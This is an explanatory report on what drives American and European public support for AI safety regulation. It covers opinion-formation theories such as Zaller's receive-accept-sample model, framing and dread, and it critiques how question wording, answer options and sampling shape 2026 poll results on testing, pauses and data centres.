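# Public support for AI safety regulation: what builds it, and which arguments persuade whom

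## How people come to hold a view on AI regulation

Public opinion on AI regulation is what people at large think the law should require of those who build and use artificial intelligence. Political scientists, psychologists, pollsters and campaigners study it because elected governments respond, at least sometimes, to what voters want. Much of the current argument is about safety standards, which are binding requirements on the developers of advanced AI, such as testing before release, incident reporting, security measures or outside audits.

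Research repeatedly finds that large majorities in many countries say they want AI regulated, but few people count AI among the most important problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues draw on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue openly for mobilising the public, and they have an interest in showing that earlier campaigns failed to do so. But as they point out, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had reported something similar to the low ranking in 2019.

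The two findings are compatible, because someone can sincerely favour testing AI systems before release and still go a year without thinking about it.

### Agreement, strength of feeling, salience and action

In polls, public support ordinarily means that a person says yes when an interviewer asks whether she agrees. Strength of feeling is how much she cares about that answer, including how hard it would be to talk her out of it and how much she would mind if her side lost. Salience is how high she ranks the issue among the problems she thinks matter most. Action, which campaigners call mobilisation, means doing something about the issue, such as voting on it, signing a petition or contacting a representative.

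Any of these can occur without the others. Most people presumably favour restaurant hygiene inspections, but hardly anyone bases their vote on them. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may feel strongly about AI, rank the cost of housing above it, and still write to her representative about AI because a letter takes ten minutes.

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known model of how opinions form in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he conceded that he had not considered in the book how deeply people are committed to the opinions they state. He had in mind Gabriel Lenz's finding that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they choose whom to vote for. Zaller suggested that such opinions may be "more than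 non-attitudes, but less than real demands".

Opinions that barely register in polls can still constrain politicians. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of commitment, but Zaller thinks Kennedy was quite possibly right. So legislators can't assume that AI is safe to ignore because it ranks low in polls. A national average can also hide what Philip Converse in 1964 called issue publics, groups with strong views on one narrow matter. Parents of teenagers, or voice actors, could form an issue public on AI even if the typical voter never thinks about it.

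Trippenbach and colleagues, citing earlier research on American policy, argue that elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when the public is not paying attention. If so, broad agreement alone does little to help a policy, which is why campaigners care about salience.

### From a message to a survey answer

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) presents evidence that polls may not simply record opinions people already hold. In 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans the same two questions six months apart, one about relations with Russia and one about the level of government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Question order also affects answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers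 first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

Converse argued that people's survey answers change from one interview to the next because many people have no real attitude on many issues and pick an option almost at random. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman thought that people hold many "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other, and that on most issues they hold reasons for both sides. In this account, people answer a question by averaging over whichever considerations are in mind, and those they have used recently come to mind more easily.

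Suppose a man holds ten considerations on AI rules, seven for and three against, and answers from one of them at random. He will favour rules 70% of the time. If asked twice, he will give the same answer both times with 58% probability (0.7² + 0.3²), even though his considerations haven't changed. If he instead goes by the majority of three independent draws, he will favour rules 78% of the time, and the chance of matching answers rises to 66%. People who have thought more about AI should therefore give steadier answers. Overall support in a poll can also stay the same while individuals keep switching sides.

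Zaller and Feldman tested their theory on a 1987 study with 457 interviews in May and 360 in June. Interviewers asked some respondents what had gone through their minds right after each answer, and asked the others to discuss the main ideas in each question before answering it. In the first group, 36% to 48% of people showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75% in the second. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and never mentioned the crisis.

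The remarks people made just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7. That figure probably overstates the support for the theory, since people who have just said yes tend to offer reasons for yes. Remarks made before the answer correlated at about 0.4, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers. On a rival account, people usually just recall a judgement they formed earlier. That seems less likely to apply to AI rules, because most people have had little occasion to form a judgement about them.

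Zaller's book added the steps that come before the interview to form the receive-accept-sample model. A person first has to receive a message. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) summarises this step as depending on the intensity of the message and her general awareness of politics. She then accepts or rejects the message. Under the book's rule for this step, reproduced in Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that clash with their political predispositions, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash. She adds whatever she accepts to her stock of considerations and samples from that stock when an interviewer questions her.

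The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she then accepts it. Political awareness raises the first chance and lowers the second. The following numbers are invented, for a message that cuts against the listener's politics. Someone who ignores the news might have a 20% chance of hearing the message and a 90% chance of then accepting it, which gives an 18% chance that she changes her mind. A keen follower of politics might have a 90% chance of hearing it and a 20% chance of accepting it, which also gives 18%. Someone in between, with a 60% chance of each, has a 36% chance of changing her mind.

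The model predicts that as long as few people can tell which political side a proposal for AI testing belongs to, a message about it should persuade almost anyone it reaches, because even well-informed people have little basis for resisting it. Once party leaders take clear sides, well-informed partisans should split along party lines. It would count against the model if people gave the same answers about AI rules months apart regardless of what else the interviewer had asked, or if the answers of people who rarely think about AI were as stable as those of people who think about it daily.

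German data fit Zaller's model reasonably well. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. As Zaller would expect, receiving and accepting had different correlates. Awareness of the EU's planned AI rules (receiving) was associated with interest in AI and active searching for information, while support for legal requirements (accepting) was associated with political alignment and with how people judged the EU rules. The direction of influence is partly an assumption, because the researchers fixed in advance that political orientation could affect the other answers and that nothing could affect political orientation.

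### Why emphasis matters, and matters less in an argument

A news story can present AI testing as a way to protect children or as red tape that holds back useful products, and neither story need contain a false statement. Researchers call this emphasis framing. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out what has become the standard account, in which an attitude is a weighted sum:

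attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is the score the person gives the policy on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight she currently gives that consideration, with the weights adding up to 1. A frame changes the weights but not the scores.

Suppose a woman rates mandatory testing +4 for protecting children and −3 for delaying useful products. If she weights the two equally, her attitude is +0.5, mildly in favour. A message about children that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises her attitude to +2.6. A message about delay that reverses those weights lowers it to −1.6. If she hears both messages, the weights may well settle back near the middle, leaving her attitude about where it began.

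Framing effects shrink when people hear both sides, partly because an opposing argument gives them a reason to question the first one. Chong and Druckman tested this in experiments with students and other adults on two issues, managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on linguistic framing more widely and also call it powerful but "not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

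An experiment that shows people one article about AI and questions them minutes later will therefore probably find close to the largest effect the article will ever have. If one-sided messages about AI changed people's views just as much when presented alongside a good reply, that would be evidence against this account.

### Dread, vivid cases and the fear of extinction

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years asking people to rate hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on a long list of qualities. These qualities fell into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. People see a dreaded hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. An unfamiliar hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. In his 1987 review, Slovic reported that dread mattered most to lay people. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier they judged it and the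 more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' ratings tracked expected deaths much more closely.

Existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, looks like an extreme case on both counts. Slovic's work therefore predicts that people who take this risk seriously will want strict rules, and that those who dread AI most will want more regulation than others do.

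Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk of extinction to have nearly the opposite effect. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that people can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They cite web searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

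This evidence is weaker than it looks. The psychological studies they rely on are mostly about other subjects, and web searches measure curiosity, not views on policy. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about loss of control. Nuclear war complicates their argument too, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did move the public. They reply that many viewers then had personal memories of bombed cities, which is plausible but is an after-the-fact explanation. The two positions may be compatible. Dread could make people more likely to support strict rules when a pollster asks, yet do little to make the issue salient because people would rather not dwell on it.

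The suicide stories may also shape views through the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide the press connected with his use of a chatbot, may lead people to think such deaths are more frequent than they are. If so, concern about AI should follow vivid cases rather than actual rates of harm, and fade as people forget them. The heuristic would not explain a steady rise in concern without such cases, or a famous case that left people's estimates unchanged. A vivid suicide makes further suicides seem more likely, but not necessarily human extinction.

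### Demand for rules as a thermostat

The theories so far treat government as a bystander. In the thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien published in 1995, policy feeds back into opinion. His central equation is short:

R = P* − P

In Wlezien's model, people's demand for more policy (R) is the amount they want (P*) minus the amount they think they have (P). A voter who wants AI regulation at 6 on a ten-point scale and believes it is at 2 has a demand of 4. If she believes a new law has raised it to 5, her demand falls to 1, though she still wants 6. Wlezien tested the model on American attitudes to public spending and found that demand for more tended to fall after spending rose.

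A major AI safety law should therefore reduce the share of people who ask for more regulation, and a visible rollback should raise it. If support for "more regulation" fell after such a law passed, campaigners could easily mistake the public's satisfaction with the law for a backlash against it.

Testing this on AI will be hard. People have to notice a law before they can react to it, which is doubtful when the issue has low salience. The technology is also changing, so people may want more regulation even as they get more. The clearest evidence against the model would be demand for regulation that kept growing after a well-known law took effect, while people's sense of the danger held steady. The German finding that support for legal requirements depends on whether people think EU rules are adequate is broadly consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence. Someone who calls the rules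 "not strict enough" has nearly answered the question about legal requirements, and a single survey cannot show change over time.

### A parent, a chatbot and a question about testing

For example, a mother who pays little attention to technology may have only a few considerations about AI, such as that it helps her son with his homework and that she does not much trust big companies. One evening she hears on the news that a teenager has died after long conversations with a chatbot. She receives the message because the coverage is heavy and she has a child of the same age, and she accepts it because her politics give her no reason to be suspicious of it.

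A week later an interviewer asks her whether companies should have to test advanced AI systems before releasing them. The story is the first thing that comes to mind, and she says yes. She is probably picturing a test for harm to children, while the legislators behind a testing bill may have had in mind tests of whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon. The pollster would record the same answer whichever test she had in mind.

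If the interviewer had first mentioned that testing might delay new medical tools, she would have had a reason to weigh against the story, and she might have said yes less firmly or even said no. Six months later, the story may have faded from her memory, and her answer may depend on her brother's redundancy or on how useful she finds the homework help. If a testing law has passed by then and she knows about it, she may say there is already enough regulation. No one has learned whether she would rank AI above the cost of living as an issue, or whether she would call her representative about it.

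### What "safety standards" means in a survey

Her case also shows why the wording of the policy matters. The German interviewers in 2023 asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and a person could say yes with almost any rule in mind, from labels on synthetic images to a ban on face recognition. Other questions are about a specific duty, such as testing before release, reporting serious incidents, securing a model against theft or letting in outside auditors, and may include who would enforce the duty or what it might cost.

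A pause in AI development stops the work, while a safety standard sets conditions on it. Liability applies after harm has occurred. Rules on particular uses of AI, such as in hiring, mostly bind the employer and may not apply to the developer. A respondent who hears "companies should test their AI" may not distinguish a binding requirement from a company's voluntary promise to test its models. A yes to "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of support for any one safety standard, and asking about a specific standard gives better evidence the more fully the question describes it.

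Researchers have studied how people form views on AI regulation with several methods, which measure different things. Opinion polls measure whether people agree with a position and, when they ask people to rank problems, how important they consider the issue, but not what caused those views. In message tests, people pick the most compelling argument from a set or turn a dial as they listen to a speech. This shows what they like to hear, but not whether it changes their minds. Randomised experiments can show whether a message changes minds, because chance alone decides who sees it, but they usually measure the change within minutes and with no opponent arguing back. Field experiments on legislators track actions such as opening an email or replying to it, which still fall short of a vote. Real campaigns and events come closest to the outcome that matters, but so much happens at once that it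 is hard to tell what made the difference.

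## What opinion polls find, and how the wording changes it

In American polls from 2026, support for regulating AI is usually between 60% and 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what pollsters asked and which answers they allowed, though opinion also moved during the year.

### National totals in 2026

The most direct recent question about safety standards is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% called it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to Choi's South Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프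 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news just before the poll and may have raised support.

In the same week, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

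In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Respondents put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator, a progressive polling project, had found 60% in favour of more regulation the previous December.

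Also in October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society and 42% think it is good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. According to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, the poll surveyed more than 2,500 people and found that most Republicans and most Democrats think the federal government does too little to regulate AI.

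Of these questions, only the Quinnipiac one with the 86% result is about binding requirements on developers, but respondents still had to guess who would write the standards and what they would cover.

### How the answer options move the totals

Polls about the pace of AI give fairly steady results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, close to the 64% that AP-NORC found in September. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher share, 71%, from a May poll by the Economist and YouGov.

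Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. In Pew's survey, 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's. People without a firm view seem to choose "about right" when they can't answer "not sure", which would make the public look more content with the pace than it is. But the surveys were seven months apart, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion.

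A moderate option can also take support away from a drastic one. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices about what American AI companies should do. 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults had backed an immediate pause. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023. The surveys differ in date and sample as well as in wording, but many people who say yes to a pause would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

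Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." That phrase is meant to make people weigh a cost, but 77% of the same respondents wanted AI slowed or stopped anyway, so for them it describes a benefit. Gallup's finding that Americans prefer to keep safety rules even if development slows has the same weakness. Answers are much closer when the question names a cost that people do mind. When Napolitan News Service (2026) set light regulation against strict rules that might let China take the lead, 43% of voters saw light regulation as the bigger risk and 33% saw strict rules that way.

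Polls on fear of extinction can also produce accurate headlines that seem to contradict each other. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll, as The Pulse of NH reports, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, which is not far from the ABC figure.

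Polls on general mood differ just as much. An NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults found 70% more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). In June the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found 56% more concerned than excited, with 19% choosing "totally neutral". Navigator Research found only 40% more anxious than hopeful, but 26% said they were equally hopeful and anxious. Navigator's survey is the most recent of the three, but its lower figure may not mean that worry is falling, since the same survey found more demand for regulation than in the previous December.

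### The AI Policy Institute's survey

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and published the full question wording with the report. Many of the questions were forced choices, in which respondents had to pick between two stated policies or say they were not sure. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

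| What respondents considered | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
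| A formal review process before release (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

The 78% figure is the most likely to appear in a headline, but it comes from the question with the weakest alternative. The "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The standards option described guardrails to stop people using AI to build biological weapons and to stop AI evading human control. Few serious opponents of regulation would recognise their view in either option.

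During the survey, federal policymakers were debating whether government review of the most capable models should be voluntary or required. On that question, the lead for oversight falls from 70 points to 43. It falls to 38 when the alternative is standards led by companies. Both leads are still large, and they are better evidence than the 78% because people actually defend these alternatives. The eight questions also differ in subject, so the range from 59% to 78% does not isolate the effect of wording.

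The survey isolates that effect better when it keeps one option and changes the alternative. Voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The institute reasonably concludes that the 63% was mostly a rejection of having no rules.

The institute did the same with local data centres. When the alternative to a ban was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centres. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centres.

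The institute goes too far when it writes that "what voters oppose most clearly is data centers without rules." The guardrails option combined safety, security and transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining, so nobody can tell which part persuaded people. Even with this option available, 38% wanted no data centre.

The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures seem to come from a different question, which asked respondents to choose between a regulated data centre and an unregulated one, with no option to refuse both. Of all voters, 73% preferred the regulated one. When respondents could refuse, fewer than half accepted the data centre. Choi reports that 72% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed a new data centre in their area.

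The survey offered three options on preemption, meaning a federal measure that stops states from making their own AI rules. It found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal legislation. AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of federal rules could instead add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would let a federal law replace state laws. Both sums are correct, but the answers do show that few people want states barred from regulating AI while no federal law exists.

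### Why agree-or-disagree statements do so well

The survey's highest numbers come from three agree-or-disagree statements. Among respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. On the other two statements, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

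Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Suppose a fifth of respondents agree with whatever they read, and three-quarters of the rest want an off switch. Then 80% will agree that "there should be an off switch" (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), and 40% will agree that "there is no need for an off switch" (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), even though only 20% believe the second statement. Pollsters can measure the real effect by giving the opposite statement to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

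Respondents can also agree without having to give up an alternative. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the statement brings to mind reasons for one side only. An off switch is especially easy to agree with because the question did not specify a mechanism. It could mean anything from cutting the power at a data centre to revoking customers' access to a model. The statement about Congress contains two claims, and someone who accepts that the risk is serious may agree with the part about Congress without thinking about it.

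The same survey gives a rough idea of how much question format matters. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. But when the choice was between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. The policies differ, since a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but they are close enough that the 82% can't be taken as a mandate for a halt.

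In the extreme case, 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, a figure that the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) puts near the top of a memo on AI polling. Anyone who wants even minimal rules for AI could agree with that statement, from an executive who wants a single light federal rule to a campaigner who wants AI development shut down.

### When sponsors describe the bill

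Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 each wrote their own poll questions in 2024. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. The AI Policy Institute told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had failed to take appropriate precautions. Its three polls that summer found 59% to 70% support.

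The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question described a new state agency, strict regulations, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that didn't carry out the orders of state bureaucrats. It also included the claim that companies would leave California and take jobs with them. Very few small start-ups would have trained models expensive enough for the bill to cover.

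The Chamber's wording was more slanted, but the institute's question also left out most of what opponents worried about. Most respondents had presumably never heard of SB 1047 until the pollster described it, so both polls largely measured reactions to a description. They are still useful for judging how a campaign could affect opinion. If voters had learned about the bill mainly from the Chamber's account, many might well have opposed it.

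Naming a politician can distort a question as much as describing a policy can. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". It then asked whether Democratic leaders should support the bill. The answers must partly measure what Democrats think of Trump.

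Sponsored polls agree with independent ones on the broad question. Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in AI policy, found 86% support for safety standards, higher than any figure in the AI Policy Institute's table. Sponsorship matters more for narrower claims. For example, Public Citizen concludes that voters in both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", which combines two policies that voters distinguish sharply when they have to choose between them.

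### How high AI ranks

Trippenbach and colleagues take their low ranking of AI from a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey. American polls since then show AI rising from a very low base, though how far depends on the question asked.

The hardest test is to ask people to name the most important issue in their own words. RMG Research did this with 2,000 registered voters from 8 to 11 June 2026 for Napolitan News Service (2026). The economy led with 32%, and climate was listed separately at 1%, but AI was not listed at all. At most 6% of voters, those whose answers were marked "other", can have named AI, unless the coders filed some answers about it under another heading, such as the economy. In the same week, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents said AI would become a more important political issue than it is today. People can evidently expect an issue to become more important without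 naming it as the most important one now.

More people choose AI when a poll lets them pick several priorities. Navigator Research asks Americans to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% included AI in December 2025. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue on the list, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%. Discussing the September figures in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) wrote that AI was still "nowhere near kitchen table issues".

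The numbers rise further when respondents can name as many priorities as they like. In an AP-NORC poll before the November midterm elections, about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new laws regulating AI, as National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports. About eight in ten said the same of living costs. When Fox News asked how urgent AI regulation was, without comparing it to other issues, 77% called it extremely or very urgent, but that doesn't show whether the issue will affect anyone's vote.

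Polls around the elections also gave conflicting pictures of how much AI mattered to voters. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1%, its founder said in a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet in exit polls, a majority said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

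These results are consistent, because a voter can name any number of major factors but only one top issue. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine that has defended data centres, argues that the 3% figure understates the importance of data centres because voters mainly worry that they will raise electricity prices, and so count the issue under the cost of living. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that much of the anger about data centres is about household bills and gives little support to rules on testing AI models.

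Mills reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, in which voters did not have to rank the issue against others. Low salience in national polls is therefore a poor guide to how people will vote on an issue directly. No comparable ballot on testing or auditing advanced AI has shown whether safety standards would do as well. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed having a data centre built in their own community, whereas a testing requirement would not put a building there.

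### Who answers, and what the margin of error covers

A margin of error describes how far a result might differ from the truth because the pollster happened to reach one set of people and not another. For a percentage near 50%, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect, which measures how much precision the pollster loses by weighting some respondents more heavily than others. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, d was 1.68. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people, and the margin was ±3.5 points instead of ±2.7.

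The simple formula, with d set to 1, makes it possible to check which pollsters allow for this.

| Poll | Respondents | How people entered the sample | Margin if d = 1 | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Probability-based panel | ±2.1 | ±2.9 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 | Random phone numbers | ±2.8 | ±3.5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | Opt-in online panels | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
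| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | Text messages and online panel | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 | Online | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |

The Future of Life Institute weighted its sample to match the national population but did not account for this in its margin of error, so the true margin must be wider than ±2.2 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute did account for weighting in its margin.

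Its larger problem is the opt-in panel. For a probability-based panel, researchers invite people chosen at random. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewers get a similar sample by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, often for small rewards, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part, and the mathematics behind the margin of error no longer strictly applies.

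The AI Policy Institute weighted its respondents by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. This can't correct for other traits, such as how much time people spend online. In Navigator's October survey, frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious, while people who rarely or never use AI were far more anxious. A panel full of heavy internet users might therefore understate concern about AI. But careless respondents who tick "agree" to finish quickly would inflate support for an off switch. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which should reduce that inflation.

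In 2023 the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. This is only some reassurance, because YouGov also relies mainly on volunteers and the two could share the same errors. Polls by AP-NORC and Quinnipiac are more reassuring because they use random samples and also find large majorities worried about AI or in favour of standards.

The biggest wording effects are too large for sampling error to explain. If a different random half of the AI Policy Institute's sample answered each version of the data-centre question, each half would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, and the difference between them would have a margin of about ±8. The 19-point fall in support for a ban is more than twice that. By the same standard, a gap of three or four points between Democrats and Republicans in this survey could easily be chance.

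### Whether the support lasts

In polls that repeat the same questions, national majorities for regulation have held steady or grown, though most of these series are short. In Navigator's polling, the share who wanted more regulation rose six points in ten months. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A majority that was only a reaction to one week of bad news would probably have faded over that time.

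But the total can stay stable while many people change their answers, as Zaller and Feldman found on other issues, and there are reasons to expect some switching here too. In March, 34% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew just some things about AI, and another 19% said they knew hardly anything. Many of them have probably never had to defend their view of AI regulation to someone who disagreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core AI questions in early 2026 and again that summer, which can reveal a shift in the national total. Finding out whether individuals keep their views would require interviewing the same people twice.

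Even that would not show how they would respond to a specific bill with costs, organised opposition and a party leader on each side. A legislator can learn from polls that voting for mandatory testing is unlikely to offend most voters today. It is much less certain whether those voters would notice if she voted against it, because few of them rank AI as their top priority.

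## Who supports regulation, and what kind they prefer

Most Americans in both parties and every age group want AI regulated. They differ more over how urgent the rules are and who should write them.

### Party, sex and income

Party matters much more on some questions than on others. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. In October, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found a wider gap among likely voters in Georgia, where 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

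The partisan gap over whether AI is moving too fast may have grown during 2026. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought it was. A second YouGov (2026) poll at the end of the month found a five-point gap. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, the figures were 76% and 54% (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). A wider gap would fit Zaller's model, in which partisans split once their leaders take sides, since President Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation. But the change could also come from comparing two pollsters with different samples.

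In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group and at every level of education doubt that government rules will work, though Republicans were divided.

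Differences between men and women are small and inconsistent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 data from American adults and found women somewhat more supportive than men of slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a study of seven countries, found no difference between men and women in how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. In a Fox News poll, women leaned towards letting the technology industry oversee AI, while men preferred Congress.

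Support for AI regulation rises with income, while worry about losing jobs to AI falls. Tech Newsday reports that 56% of Americans with household incomes under $50,000 worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with high incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than otherwise similar people with low incomes, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. Better-educated people also agreed more strongly, but occupation made no clear difference.

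### Whether the young or the old worry more

Polls differ on which age group is more worried about AI. Older Americans were more worried in May polls by Fox News and YouGov, but younger Americans were more worried in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from early in the year, and in AP-NORC's September poll.

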